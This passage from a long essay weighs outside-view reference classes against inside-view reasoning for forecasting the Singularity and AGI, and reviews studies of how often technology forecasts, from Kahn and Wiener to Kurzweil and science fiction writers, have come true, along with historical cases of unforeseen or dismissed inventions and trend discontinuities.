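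The mistake he saw in Kurzweil's chart is one that economists know from the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in economic data holds only while the behaviour behind it stays the same. In the 1960s, for example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relation known as the Phillips curve, and governments seemed able to lower unemployment by allowing more inflation. When the US central bank let inflation rise, employers and workers came to expect it, and the relation shifted. By this reasoning, any growth curve that depends on human thinking becomes unreliable once something else does the thinking.

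Engineers have used ever better computers to design chips for decades, yet chips have still only improved at the same pace. Perhaps each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and better tools just make up for it. Yudkowsky considered something like this and thought it would be too much of a coincidence if chips got much harder to design just as AI took over the work. That is reasonable, but he also admitted that nobody can observe the difficulty directly.

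Moore's law also offers a test of the two methods. Processors got faster at doing one step after another for decades, and extrapolating that trend would have meant expecting it to continue. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, described an inside view that did better, on which heat would stop the trend around 2005 because energy use per calculation was not falling fast enough. The trend stopped in 2004. A researcher who looked into this for Muehlhauser reported in the comments that engineers had seen the obstacles well in advance and got the timing about right. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the trend definitely would stop, and the industry's roadmaps had wildly optimistic speed targets until 2007. The engineers could use their inside view to identify the obstacles, but not to determine whether somebody would find a way round them, which is the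 sort of thing a forecast of AGI also has to get right.

### Hanson's answers

Hanson had replied to an earlier version of these criticisms in 2008. Yudkowsky had written a parable in which Plato argues that death is like sleep, so our souls must live on in Hades. In his response, *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson denied that his growth class was the only or best outside view, or that it beat every inside view. He thought both kinds of view were useful and "typically of roughly comparable value".

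Hanson also regarded choosing a class as an ordinary statistical problem. Anyone who compares cases has to decide which to include, how to describe them and what kind of model relates them. When people are more uncertain, they disagree more about these choices, and the outside view becomes less useful. But uncertainty also weakens inside views, because someone with a causal model has to guess at many unknown quantities and can follow only a few of the factors involved. Hanson therefore saw no general rule that the inside view gains an advantage over the outside view as problems become less familiar. This is a good objection to the weak inside view. Yudkowsky's best defence is that he claims little for it, since a vague prediction has fewer ways to be wrong, though it is also less useful for planning.

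Hanson replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2010 post. He agreed that the two views differ in degree, and said it matters which abstractions a forecaster uses and how well grounded they are. Outside views mostly rely on surface features that many people have found useful, such as the size of an economy, while inside views rely more on internal features and longer chains of inference. In another 2008 post, he had argued for caution because new concepts are far too easy to invent. He said we should test them on familiar problems before using them on distant ones, where we can't tell whether they work.

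Hanson's point explains the homework example rather well, since "days before the deadline" is a surface feature that anyone can check. But a feature that is easy to measure can still mislead. Governments carefully measure inflation and unemployment, which are both surface features, and the relation between them shifted anyway. Good measurement makes us more confident about what happened in the past. Whether the pattern will last depends on its causes, and Hanson's preference for surface features helps less with that question.

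Yudkowsky asked what should happen after someone says that their abstractions are closer to the surface, and whether that person simply wins. He suggested listing the past events without labels and asking how much we can learn from them about the new one. Hanson suggested comparing how reliable and how ambiguous the concepts are, and how well they have worked for other people. If Yudkowsky wanted to rely on "intelligence" and "self-improving", Hanson said, he should explain what those words leave out and why that is safe to ignore. Yudkowsky did not object. By this stage they were much closer on method than their original posts suggest.

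Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed widely about what it implied. When they discussed whether advanced aliens would be peaceful, Hanson said the obvious outside view was past cases of contact. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't a trend line showing that contacts become more peaceful as technology advances, which would imply very peaceful aliens. He suspected that in cases like this people decide on the answer first, then look for a reference class that gives it.

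The disagreement also affected how they pictured the future. Hanson imagined an economy of human minds copied into software, because we know a good deal about human minds and what they can do. Yudkowsky expected faster, larger and better-designed minds to matter much more than extra copies, since no number of chimpanzees can do the work of one human. In response to a draft of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, Hanson said that every model leaves things out, and that leaving a factor out doesn't mean treating it as negligible. Yudkowsky agreed in general, but said that including the factors missing here would always raise the estimate, so it was bound to be too low.

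### Classes that are hard to vary

One remedy for shopping around for a reference class is to accept only classes that people can't easily swap for others. Yudkowsky had asked for this in 2005, in the email exchange with Hanson titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He objected that Hanson already had a fair idea of what his proposed collection of unprecedented predictions would show, and asked why Hanson shouldn't use all predictions about technology instead, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no existing list to consult, so whoever made one would tend to remember the cases that suited them. Yudkowsky thought that in a proper outside view, a forecaster can look up the past cases in a statistical paper or get them from an expert.

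This is a sound rule for avoiding self-deception. Applied strictly, it rules out all four classes for the Singularity, including Yudkowsky's own, and leaves no outside view. A milder version would define the class before counting its successes, then check whether small changes to the definition change the answer. taw's class does badly on that check because its zero successes depend on what counts as a new world.

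### Using several classes at once

Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, proposed using many outside views and weighting each by how relevant it seems. The forecaster can then adjust the result with an inside view if there is a good reason to. Muehlhauser's example was choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food together point to a Thai restaurant. If someone then gives you a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, it makes sense to reconsider, because your choice didn't take it into account.

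*Combining Forecasts* does this with numbers to estimate whether a book called *Will* would stay in the top three of a bestseller list. The class with the most data, all books in the top three the week before, was also the least similar to *Will*. A much more similar class contained only two books, one of which had stayed in the top three. *Combining Forecasts* suggests scoring each class out of ten for both its amount of data and its similarity, then taking a weighted average.

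For the Singularity, the calculation is:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is the probability that one class gives, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose someone is nearly convinced by taw and gives 90 percent of the weight to taw's class, which yields 0, and the other 10 percent to a class that yields 20 percent. The result is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 percent. With 99 percent of the weight on taw's class, it would be 0.2 percent. It reaches zero only if taw's class gets all the weight or every other class with any weight also yields zero.

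The exact success rate in taw's class of failed prophecies therefore matters less than it seems to. If that class gave 1 percent instead of 0, the answer would rise from 2 percent to 2.9 percent. If the other class got 20 percent of the weight instead of 10, the answer would double. With taw's class at 0 percent, even an enthusiast who gives it half the weight can't get an answer above 50 percent, however promising the other classes look.

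These results depend on adding the probabilities. Some forecasters multiply them instead, using a geometric mean, and then a single class with a probability of zero makes the whole answer zero, however little weight it has. Adding is the right method if the weight of a class is the probability that it is the right guide. If we multiplied, we would have to be sure that taw's zero is a real impossibility and not just a run of failures.

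It might also be a mistake to assume that only one class is right. Muehlhauser deliberately wrote "combination" rather than "averaging". A commenter explained the distinction with a 2011 machine learning paper by Monteith and colleagues. The standard Bayesian way of averaging models assumes that exactly one of them is true, and it tends to settle on a single model as data come in. In the paper's tests, a method that allowed a mixture of models to be closest to the truth did better. The Singularity could easily be a similar case, partly resembling the Industrial Revolution and partly unprecedented.

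Mixing classes also answers one of Yudkowsky's complaints, that forecasts from a single class are too exact. He didn't think anyone should be able to know that the next growth mode will take between a month and a year to double the economy. A forecaster who uses several classes gets a wider range. People still have to choose the weights, though, and they can choose them to suit themselves, just as they could choose a class. But mixing makes their disagreement smaller. In the example above, a person who gives taw's class 90 percent of the weight ends up at 2 percent, one who gives it 50 percent ends up at 10 percent, and both can see that they disagree about the weight.

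### Changing the words, and changing the class

Muehlhauser also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to remind people that there are others. A commenter noted that mathematicians similarly write "an algebraic closure" as a reminder that somebody had to choose one. Muehlhauser supported the suggestion with a study in which gender-neutral language reduced male bias. Years later, another commenter warned that the study probably hadn't survived psychology's replication crisis, but still found such rewordings helpful.

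Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wanted to go further. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he asked people to stop using the term altogether. He had heard it applied to trend extrapolation, trusting experts, averaging several methods and the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. His lists of things people call outside views and things they call inside views both included the same well-known model of when AI will arrive. He worried that the good record of real reference classes, such as past building projects, makes the other methods look more scientific than they are. He wanted people to name the method they were using, and to call it an analogy if they had only a few loosely similar cases.

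Kokotajlo was also sceptical of the popular practice of averaging an outside view and an inside view with weights chosen by intuition. He pointed out that Tetlock's forecasting tournaments don't support this, though people claim they do. His warning applies fairly to Muehlhauser's method when the weights are guesses. His proposed ban on the term "outside view" had less support. One reviewer objected that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too, and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved his own forecasts. He would have preferred Kokotajlo to ask people to be more specific. Kokotajlo called that version very sensible but stood by his own. Being specific is enough for taw's argument, because if taw had written "by analogy with religious prophecy", few readers would have thought that experiments on Christmas shopping supported the conclusion.

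*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025), a post about careers and personal projects, raises the possibility that a reference class can be right for years and then go out of date. It argues that the usual failure rates for start-ups and research come from people who worked without AI, and that these rates are becoming as useless as travel times from the age of horses. In its view, a project can still fail completely, but the best possible result is now much better, so people should be more ambitious. A mathematician replied that AI had made him perhaps 1.25 times as productive at best, and asked who was getting the fivefold gains. One person's experience in August 2025 is weak evidence about later systems, but his question was reasonable because the post included no measurements.

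The reasoning is the same as Lucas's, that old rates stop applying when the causes change. It is more convincing for start-ups than for the Singularity. A founder can check whether AI has changed the work by seeing how long the work now takes. Anyone who uses the same argument to reject taw's class has to assume that AI is different from everything prophets promised before, which is what taw disputed. The post also uses reference classes itself. In discussing how people should live through such a change, it draws on those who lived through the invention of writing, the Industrial Revolution and the rise of computers.

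## How often have predicted technologies arrived?

Of taw's success rates, the tiny one for predictions based on remote technology is the easiest to check, because researchers have counted how many predictions came true in several large sets of old technology forecasts. The success rates they found range from 3 percent to 89 percent. Much of the variation comes from what each researcher counted as a success, and some comes from whose forecasts they chose.

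### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant the expert wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the hundred passed, with an average rating of 2 or better.

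The experts gave some of their highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to the home, and some of their lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were judged correct, against less than half in other fields. Albright argued that this was because computing had already been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

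The economist John Kay wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicine would have expected far more change than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Kay also pointed out that a forecast can fail even when the engineering is possible. Automated grocery stores were feasible by the 1990s, but people didn't want them.

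Older forecasts did about as well. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions Americans had made in those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts were hardly better than anyone else, and predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change.

### From 76 percent to 14 percent

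Forecasts of military technology had the highest success rate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about what armies would have by 2020. Their five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored the forecasts, giving partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

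Kott and Perconti used a generous standard for whether a technology had arrived. They counted a forecast as entirely true if anyone in any developed country had built a system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. They had a good reason, since armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it. But most people who predict a technology expect others to use it.

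They also tried two looser measures. The success rate is 81 percent if every forecast that was at least half right counts, and 89 percent if it is enough that researchers have made significant progress and are still working on the technology. The last measure may be useful for managing a research budget, but it is weak evidence of arrival, because people can work on something for decades without finishing it. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, written for the NATO Defense College in 2025, the same two researchers summarised the record as 76 percent or better, depending on the definition.

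Kott and Perconti had held senior posts at the US Army's research laboratory, and their judges worked for the Army, so they were all insiders to this kind of forecasting. Armies also pay for many of the technologies their planners predict, which probably makes those predictions easier to fulfil than a science fiction writer's.

At the other extreme, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted year. The margin allowed was 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. By this rule, 38 or 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those eleven or more years ahead did.

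Suppose someone in 2000 predicted that a technology would arrive in 2015. The margin is 30 percent of 15 years, or four and a half years either way, so the forecast failed if the technology arrived in 2009 or 2021. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it. So the 14 percent measures how well people can time an arrival, and the share of these technologies that eventually arrived must be higher.

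The choice of scoring rule matters more here than the length of the forecast. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell with time, yet Kott and Perconti's forecasts looked further ahead and scored five times as high. Kott and Perconti also describe a study of 18 predictions about mental health care over thirty years. Thirteen were right, but half of the 18 were predictions that something would *not* happen. To see the effect of time, we have to compare forecasts under the same rule. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 and 2019, which volunteers later scored on the same scale. About as many of the 2009 predictions were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

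The studies agree much more about which fields are easier to forecast. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87 for accuracy, while those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they couldn't tell why from their data. These results give a little more reason to trust predictions of AGI, since AGI is software.

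### Flying cars and driverless taxis

A forecaster who was wrong only about the date has a better record than one whose technology never came, but it can take a long time to tell them apart. Flying cars are the standard example of a technology that never came. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reviews them every year alongside the predictions with dates that he made in 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he notes that the term used to mean a vehicle that could drive on roads and fly, but now usually means an electric aircraft that takes off vertically and carries passengers between fixed landing sites.

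Even that easier version is late. A 2022 forecast put worldwide revenue from such air taxis at $1.5 billion in 2025, but Brooks reports that the actual figure was zero. Joby and Archer, the two leading American developers, have since delayed their first passenger operations to 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*), and were still working towards certification in November 2026.

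Whether flying cars count as a failed prediction depends on how predictions are judged. One company takes orders for a single-seat electric aircraft at $190,000. Brooks describes a journalist who needed seven days of training and a lot of anti-nausea medicine to fly it. Kott and Perconti's judges might have counted a prediction of flying cars as correct because the aircraft is on sale, but it does not fulfil the prediction that families would commute by air.

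Self-driving cars are harder to judge. Brooks kept a chart of twenty industry forecasts about them, of which eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true. Yet by then Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying passengers in five American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks is reluctant to call this the technology that the industry promised, because the cars still need help from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many requests for help came in at once that stationary cars blocked intersections. A more lenient judge would say that driverless taxis arrived several years late, but either way the companies' dates were far too early.

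Since taw's conclusion had no deadline, the fairest comparison is with predicted technologies that arrived at any time. But a prediction with no deadline can never be proved wrong, so a forecaster who keeps moving the date should lose some credibility each time, even though the technology may still come.

### Novelists, futurists and their judges

Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to examine the track record of people who had thought about the future but weren't famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. The research firm Arb went through about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) gives the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead.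 In the table, "difficult" predictions are those that Arb thought went beyond existing trends or were unusually detailed for their time. The last column, which Karnofsky did not use, counts every ambiguous case and near miss as a failure.

| Predictions | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate with them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
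| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Asimov, difficult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% | 36% |
| Clarke, difficult | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% | 50% |
| Heinlein, difficult | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on their phone screens, but he also predicted that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth, but he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983.

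Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions did no worse than their others, which is surprising if bold forecasts usually fail. This may be partly because the scorers judged difficulty afterwards. The top grade on their scale was "prescient", and people are more likely to call a prediction prescient if they know it came true. Heinlein had only one success in 17 clear cases, which is what a sceptic would have expected from all three.

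Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, got much lower numbers. Luu took futurists from a list on Wikipedia and graded their predictions as written, counting near misses as wrong. Kurzweil scored 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Most of the others made predictions that were too vague or too far in the future to score.

Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis announced that 86 percent of Kurzweil's predictions had been right, citing a list of them. Luu went through that list and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate, or 7 percent, had come true. Someone who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the volunteers' scoring of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, attributed such gaps to vague wording, which lets a charitable reader think a prediction basically true when a less charitable one wouldn't.

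The method of combining scores also affects the measured success rate. Volunteers scored Kurzweil's 105 predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false, and 12 percent of all their votes were for "true". Luu correctly objected that this is a share of votes, not of predictions. When he averaged the votes on each prediction and rounded to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 were rated true. But his method is severe, because a few dissenting votes are enough to keep a prediction from getting the top grade.

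Luu also thought that Arb had scored the novelists too generously. Arb had given full marks to a passage by Asimov that only asked questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and to another that said something "may well" happen. But some of Arb's mistakes seem to go the other way. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and people were in orbit twelve years later. A reader of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong complained that Arb had marked this prediction wrong. In a small later test, Spicer's *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* used language models to re-score some of Asimov's predictions by nearly the same rules. Seven of the ten that could be matched got the same score as before, and the models generally gave lower scores than Arb had.

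The table shows that ambiguous cases alone can't explain the gap between Arb's results and Luu's. Counting them all as failures lowers the three novelists' combined success rate from 44 to 37 percent, still several times Kurzweil's 7 percent. The rest of the gap must come from Luu's stricter reading of the predictions and from differences in whose predictions were assessed. Futurists become well known by making exciting claims, and Luu found that they rarely studied their mistakes.

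Luu found better forecasters by picking people he remembered as having been right, a method he admitted was biased. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, made nine predictions, mostly about the following five or ten years, and got about half right. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets. He mostly bets against people who make rash claims, so his record gives some support to taw's outlook. But he chooses which bets to take, and as Luu points out, someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is almost certain.

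No comparable success rate exists for older predictions of AI, partly because many of them can't be judged right or wrong by a given year. Armstrong and Sotala, who collected and classified such predictions in 2012, found that some were conditional, such as Hanson's 1994 claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap and easy to copy. Others were plans, which are claims only that a method would work if somebody tried it. Forecasts for the next twelve months are easier to score. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists 31 hits among 59 such forecasts made between 2018 and 2024, but these concern much smaller events.

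### Predictions as large as the Singularity

None of these records has a success rate of zero. Judges of ordinary strictness usually count between a third and a half of predictions made decades ahead as correct. The success rate for serious technological predictions, a class that includes AGI, is therefore far above taw's figure of zero. The rate is "tiny" only when the strictest judges score the most excitable futurists.

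An intelligence explosion or a new growth mode fits much less well, because hardly any of the successful predictions were about changes that large. Reading documents on a phone didn't change how fast the economy doubles. Luu's post includes some predictions that come closer in size. In 1970 the writer Alvin Toffler expected people to colonise the oceans long before 2000. The physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote in 1981 that there would be many space colonies by about 2010. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. All three were wrong. These are only three cases, from a post largely about why futurists fail, so they can't give us a success rate. But they suggest it would be a mistake to apply the novelists' 44 percent to the largest predictions.

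Wise's older study supports the same conclusion, because it found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of new technologies than the technologies themselves. "Somebody will build AGI" is a prediction about a technology, while "AGI will make the economy double every few months" is about an effect. Albright's explanation for the success of computer forecasts is that the forecasters extended a steady trend. This also supports predictions of AGI more than predictions of an explosion, which would break such a trend.

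The samples also contain only technologies that somebody predicted, so failing to predict even the most important invention of the century doesn't lower a forecaster's score. Kott and Perconti considered this a more serious limitation than any disagreement between their judges. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that the existing studies share many weaknesses and that the ideal remedy would be new forecasting experiments, each of which would take at least ten years to produce results.

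The records are more informative about how confident people should be. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their hundred innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that they probably meant this literally, because they also gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations with odds as high as five to one, or 83 percent. They must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that. About 45 percent of the main list came true. People are less overconfident on general-knowledge questions, where they are typically right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure.

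Karnofsky was more hopeful about the same numbers. He thought past forecasters had been overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. That seems a fair reading, and it counts against both sides of the argument on LessWrong. taw had too low an opinion of technological predictions in general, but many of taw's opponents were about as sure of the Singularity as Kahn and Wiener had been of their list, and they were predicting something much larger.

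## How often do technologies arrive that were unforeseen or ruled out?

Counts of old predictions leave out every invention that nobody predicted, and some of taw's critics built a reply on that omission. Important technologies often arrive without anyone having foreseen them, or after experts have declared them impossible. On this view, the failure of prophets is no sign that large changes are rare. The reply is easier to assess if we sort technologies by whether anyone predicted them and whether they arrived:

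| | Arrived | Has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody predicted it** | Powered flight | Families commuting by flying car |
| **Nobody predicted it** | X-rays | Nobody can give an example |

A success rate for predictions covers only the technologies that someone predicted. If 400 unpredicted inventions arrive in a century instead of 40, life changes far more, but the success rate stays the same.

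The bottom row has no success rate because nobody can count the things that no one thought of and that never happened. We can only count how many unpredicted inventions arrive in a given period.

A technology that arrived after experts had ruled it out usually belongs in the top row, as a prediction that came true, because people seldom rule out a technology unless somebody has proposed it. Such cases count against taw's "tiny" success rate for predictions of remote technology, but they aren't evidence about the bottom row.

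### A new metal or a new force

People had predicted flight for centuries. Aviation Quotations, an online collection, includes an 1809 letter in which the English engineer George Cayley expected families to travel by air at 20 to 100 miles per hour. Others had long ruled it out. In May 1782 the French astronomer Joseph de Lalande wrote that only a fool would expect anyone to rise into the air and float there. Eighteen months later, two men flew over Paris in a balloon. Wilbur Wright recalled in a court deposition, which Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* reprints, that people used human flight as "the standard of impossibility".

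The most famous denial came from the American astronomer Simon Newcomb in September 1901. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, he argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice the weight. He concluded that the smallest machines would fly first and that the first successful one would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought inventors would need "some new metal or some new force" to carry even one person.

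The rule about weight and area is correct. Newcomb was wrong to imagine the wing as a sheet of metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, which would have to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. The Wrights made their wings stiff with a light wooden frame, which they covered with cloth and braced with struts and wire. Newcomb also overlooked flights that others had already made. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, a history of the Wrights, Samuel Langley's steam-driven model flew twice in May 1896 and proved that a large powered model could fly. Otto Lilienthal had made glides of more than 750 feet. Newcomb repeated his case in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew.

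Wilbur Wright had been pessimistic too. The brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, and they left the test site thinking their experiments had failed. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's account, in which he predicted that people would fly one day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". In a 1908 speech in Paris he said fifty years, and Orville later remembered it as a thousand. In Wilbur's own versions, he never called flight impossible. But his estimate was wrong by decades, even though he knew more about the problem than almost anyone alive. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates for AGI, early or late.

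Predictions about the effects of flight were worse. In 1864 Victor Hugo wrote that the balloon would abolish all frontiers, make armies vanish and liberate mankind. Balloons already existed and aeroplanes followed, but none of the changes Hugo predicted happened. taw could fairly count this prediction among the failures.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, defends the remark. Rutherford was discussing experiments that used an accelerator to fire protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but so few hit one that the process used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right about that method,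 and according to one report of the speech, he limited his claim to the means and knowledge of the time.

The historian John Jenkin doubts that Rutherford believed his famously wrong forecast about atomic energy. Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might offer a way to release this energy, but deliberately played down the possibility because he feared a devastating new weapon.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper in London and was still thinking about it when he crossed a street and thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight, and the reaction would sustain itself. H. G. Wells had already predicted atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which Szilard had read, although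 Wells had no idea how one would work.

Szilard hardly knew either. Restricted Data, a historian's blog about nuclear weapons, examines the patent he filed in 1934. Its main scheme needed a particle made of two neutrons, which no one had observed. Carbon would absorb this particle and emit an ordinary neutron, then beryllium would absorb that neutron and emit another double one. Each reaction would cause only one more, so the process could never grow. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but that reaction consumes energy. He knew of no element that would do what he needed. The historian concludes that scientists in 1934 were reasonable to dismiss the patent, and that Szilard's advantage came later, when chemists in Germany discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei split. By then he had already thought about what a chain reaction would make possible.

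Even then, other physicists were doubtful. Early in 1939 Isidor Rabi took Szilard's concern to Enrico Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said there was a "remote" possibility, by which he meant 10 percent. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, retells the exchange. Fermi led the team that produced the first chain reaction on 2 December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea.

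Fermi's estimate of 10 percent may have been reasonable, since about one in ten events given that probability should happen. An estimate of zero would have been indefensible, but a low one was defensible throughout the 1930s because scientists did not discover the fact that settled the question until late in the decade.

### Clarke's two lists

Arthur C. Clarke, whose own predictions did fairly well when Arb scored them, collected cases like these in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He thought prophets failed in two ways. Some had all the facts they needed but refused to accept what those facts implied, and Newcomb was his main example. Others reasoned well but lacked a vital fact that no one had yet discovered. The French philosopher Auguste Comte, for instance, concluded that astronomers could never learn much about the stars beyond their positions. He could not have foreseen the spectroscope,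 which lets astronomers work out what a star is made of from its light.

Clarke drew a general rule from Rutherford's case and called it Clarke's Law. Under this rule, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints the passage.

Clarke also drew up two lists. The "unexpected" list has discoveries that surprised almost everyone, such as X-rays, photography and nuclear energy. The "expected" list has old ideas, some of which have come about, such as cars, flying machines and robots, and others which haven't, such as invisibility, immortality and telepathy. The expected list covers the whole top row of the table, both successes and failures, but the unexpected list can contain only successes. Comparing the lists therefore can't show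 that unexpected inventions do better.

The lists are also less objective than they look. In The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly knew of no data behind them. As Kelly describes the method, Clarke asked himself whether a brilliant inventor of the past, such as Leonardo da Vinci, would understand what a modern invention was for or be baffled by it. This test doesn't measure whether anyone predicted the invention, so nuclear energy counts as unexpected even though Wells had put it in a novel.

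Kelly used the same test to extend the lists. He put genetically modified crops among the expected inventions, because farmers have always bred plants, and DNA fingerprinting among the unexpected ones. He also counted virtual reality as unexpected because he could find no good analogy for it, though dreams seem a fair one. He suggested that people foresee the inventions they can picture. Artificial minds are very easy to picture, and storytellers have long described them.

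### Searching for sudden jumps

Anecdotes can't show how often technology surprises people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to measure something close to it. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, researchers examined 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They looked for points at which progress ran far ahead of what trend extrapolation would have predicted, and measured each jump in years:

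size of jump = (new value − previous value) / past yearly progress − years since the previous value

In their example, a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention has since taken it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". Because many of the older trends are patchy, they also judged whether each jump was a clear break from the trend or might be noise.

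| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| More than 10 years, and a clear break | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, and a clear break | 14 | 12 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the ten events that caused the 14 jumps in the last row. The largest recent one was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Another event was the discovery of a new superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductors that worked at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, but in 1987 researchers found one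 that worked at more than 90.

Several of the others mattered much less. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile, but it was not much use as a weapon. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Some inventions that changed many lives, including penicillin and the printing press, made no clear jump in the trends the researchers checked. The two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps of more than ten years' progress either.

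The *Great Eastern* also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the curve used to measure it. If warships, the best available comparison, had been growing exponentially, the ship would have been about 400 years ahead of its time. But their size had been rising along a steeper curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and by that measure the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Ships did not become infinitely large, and nobody built a bigger one for about forty years, which is a small reason to be cautious about predicting a singularity by extending a curve.

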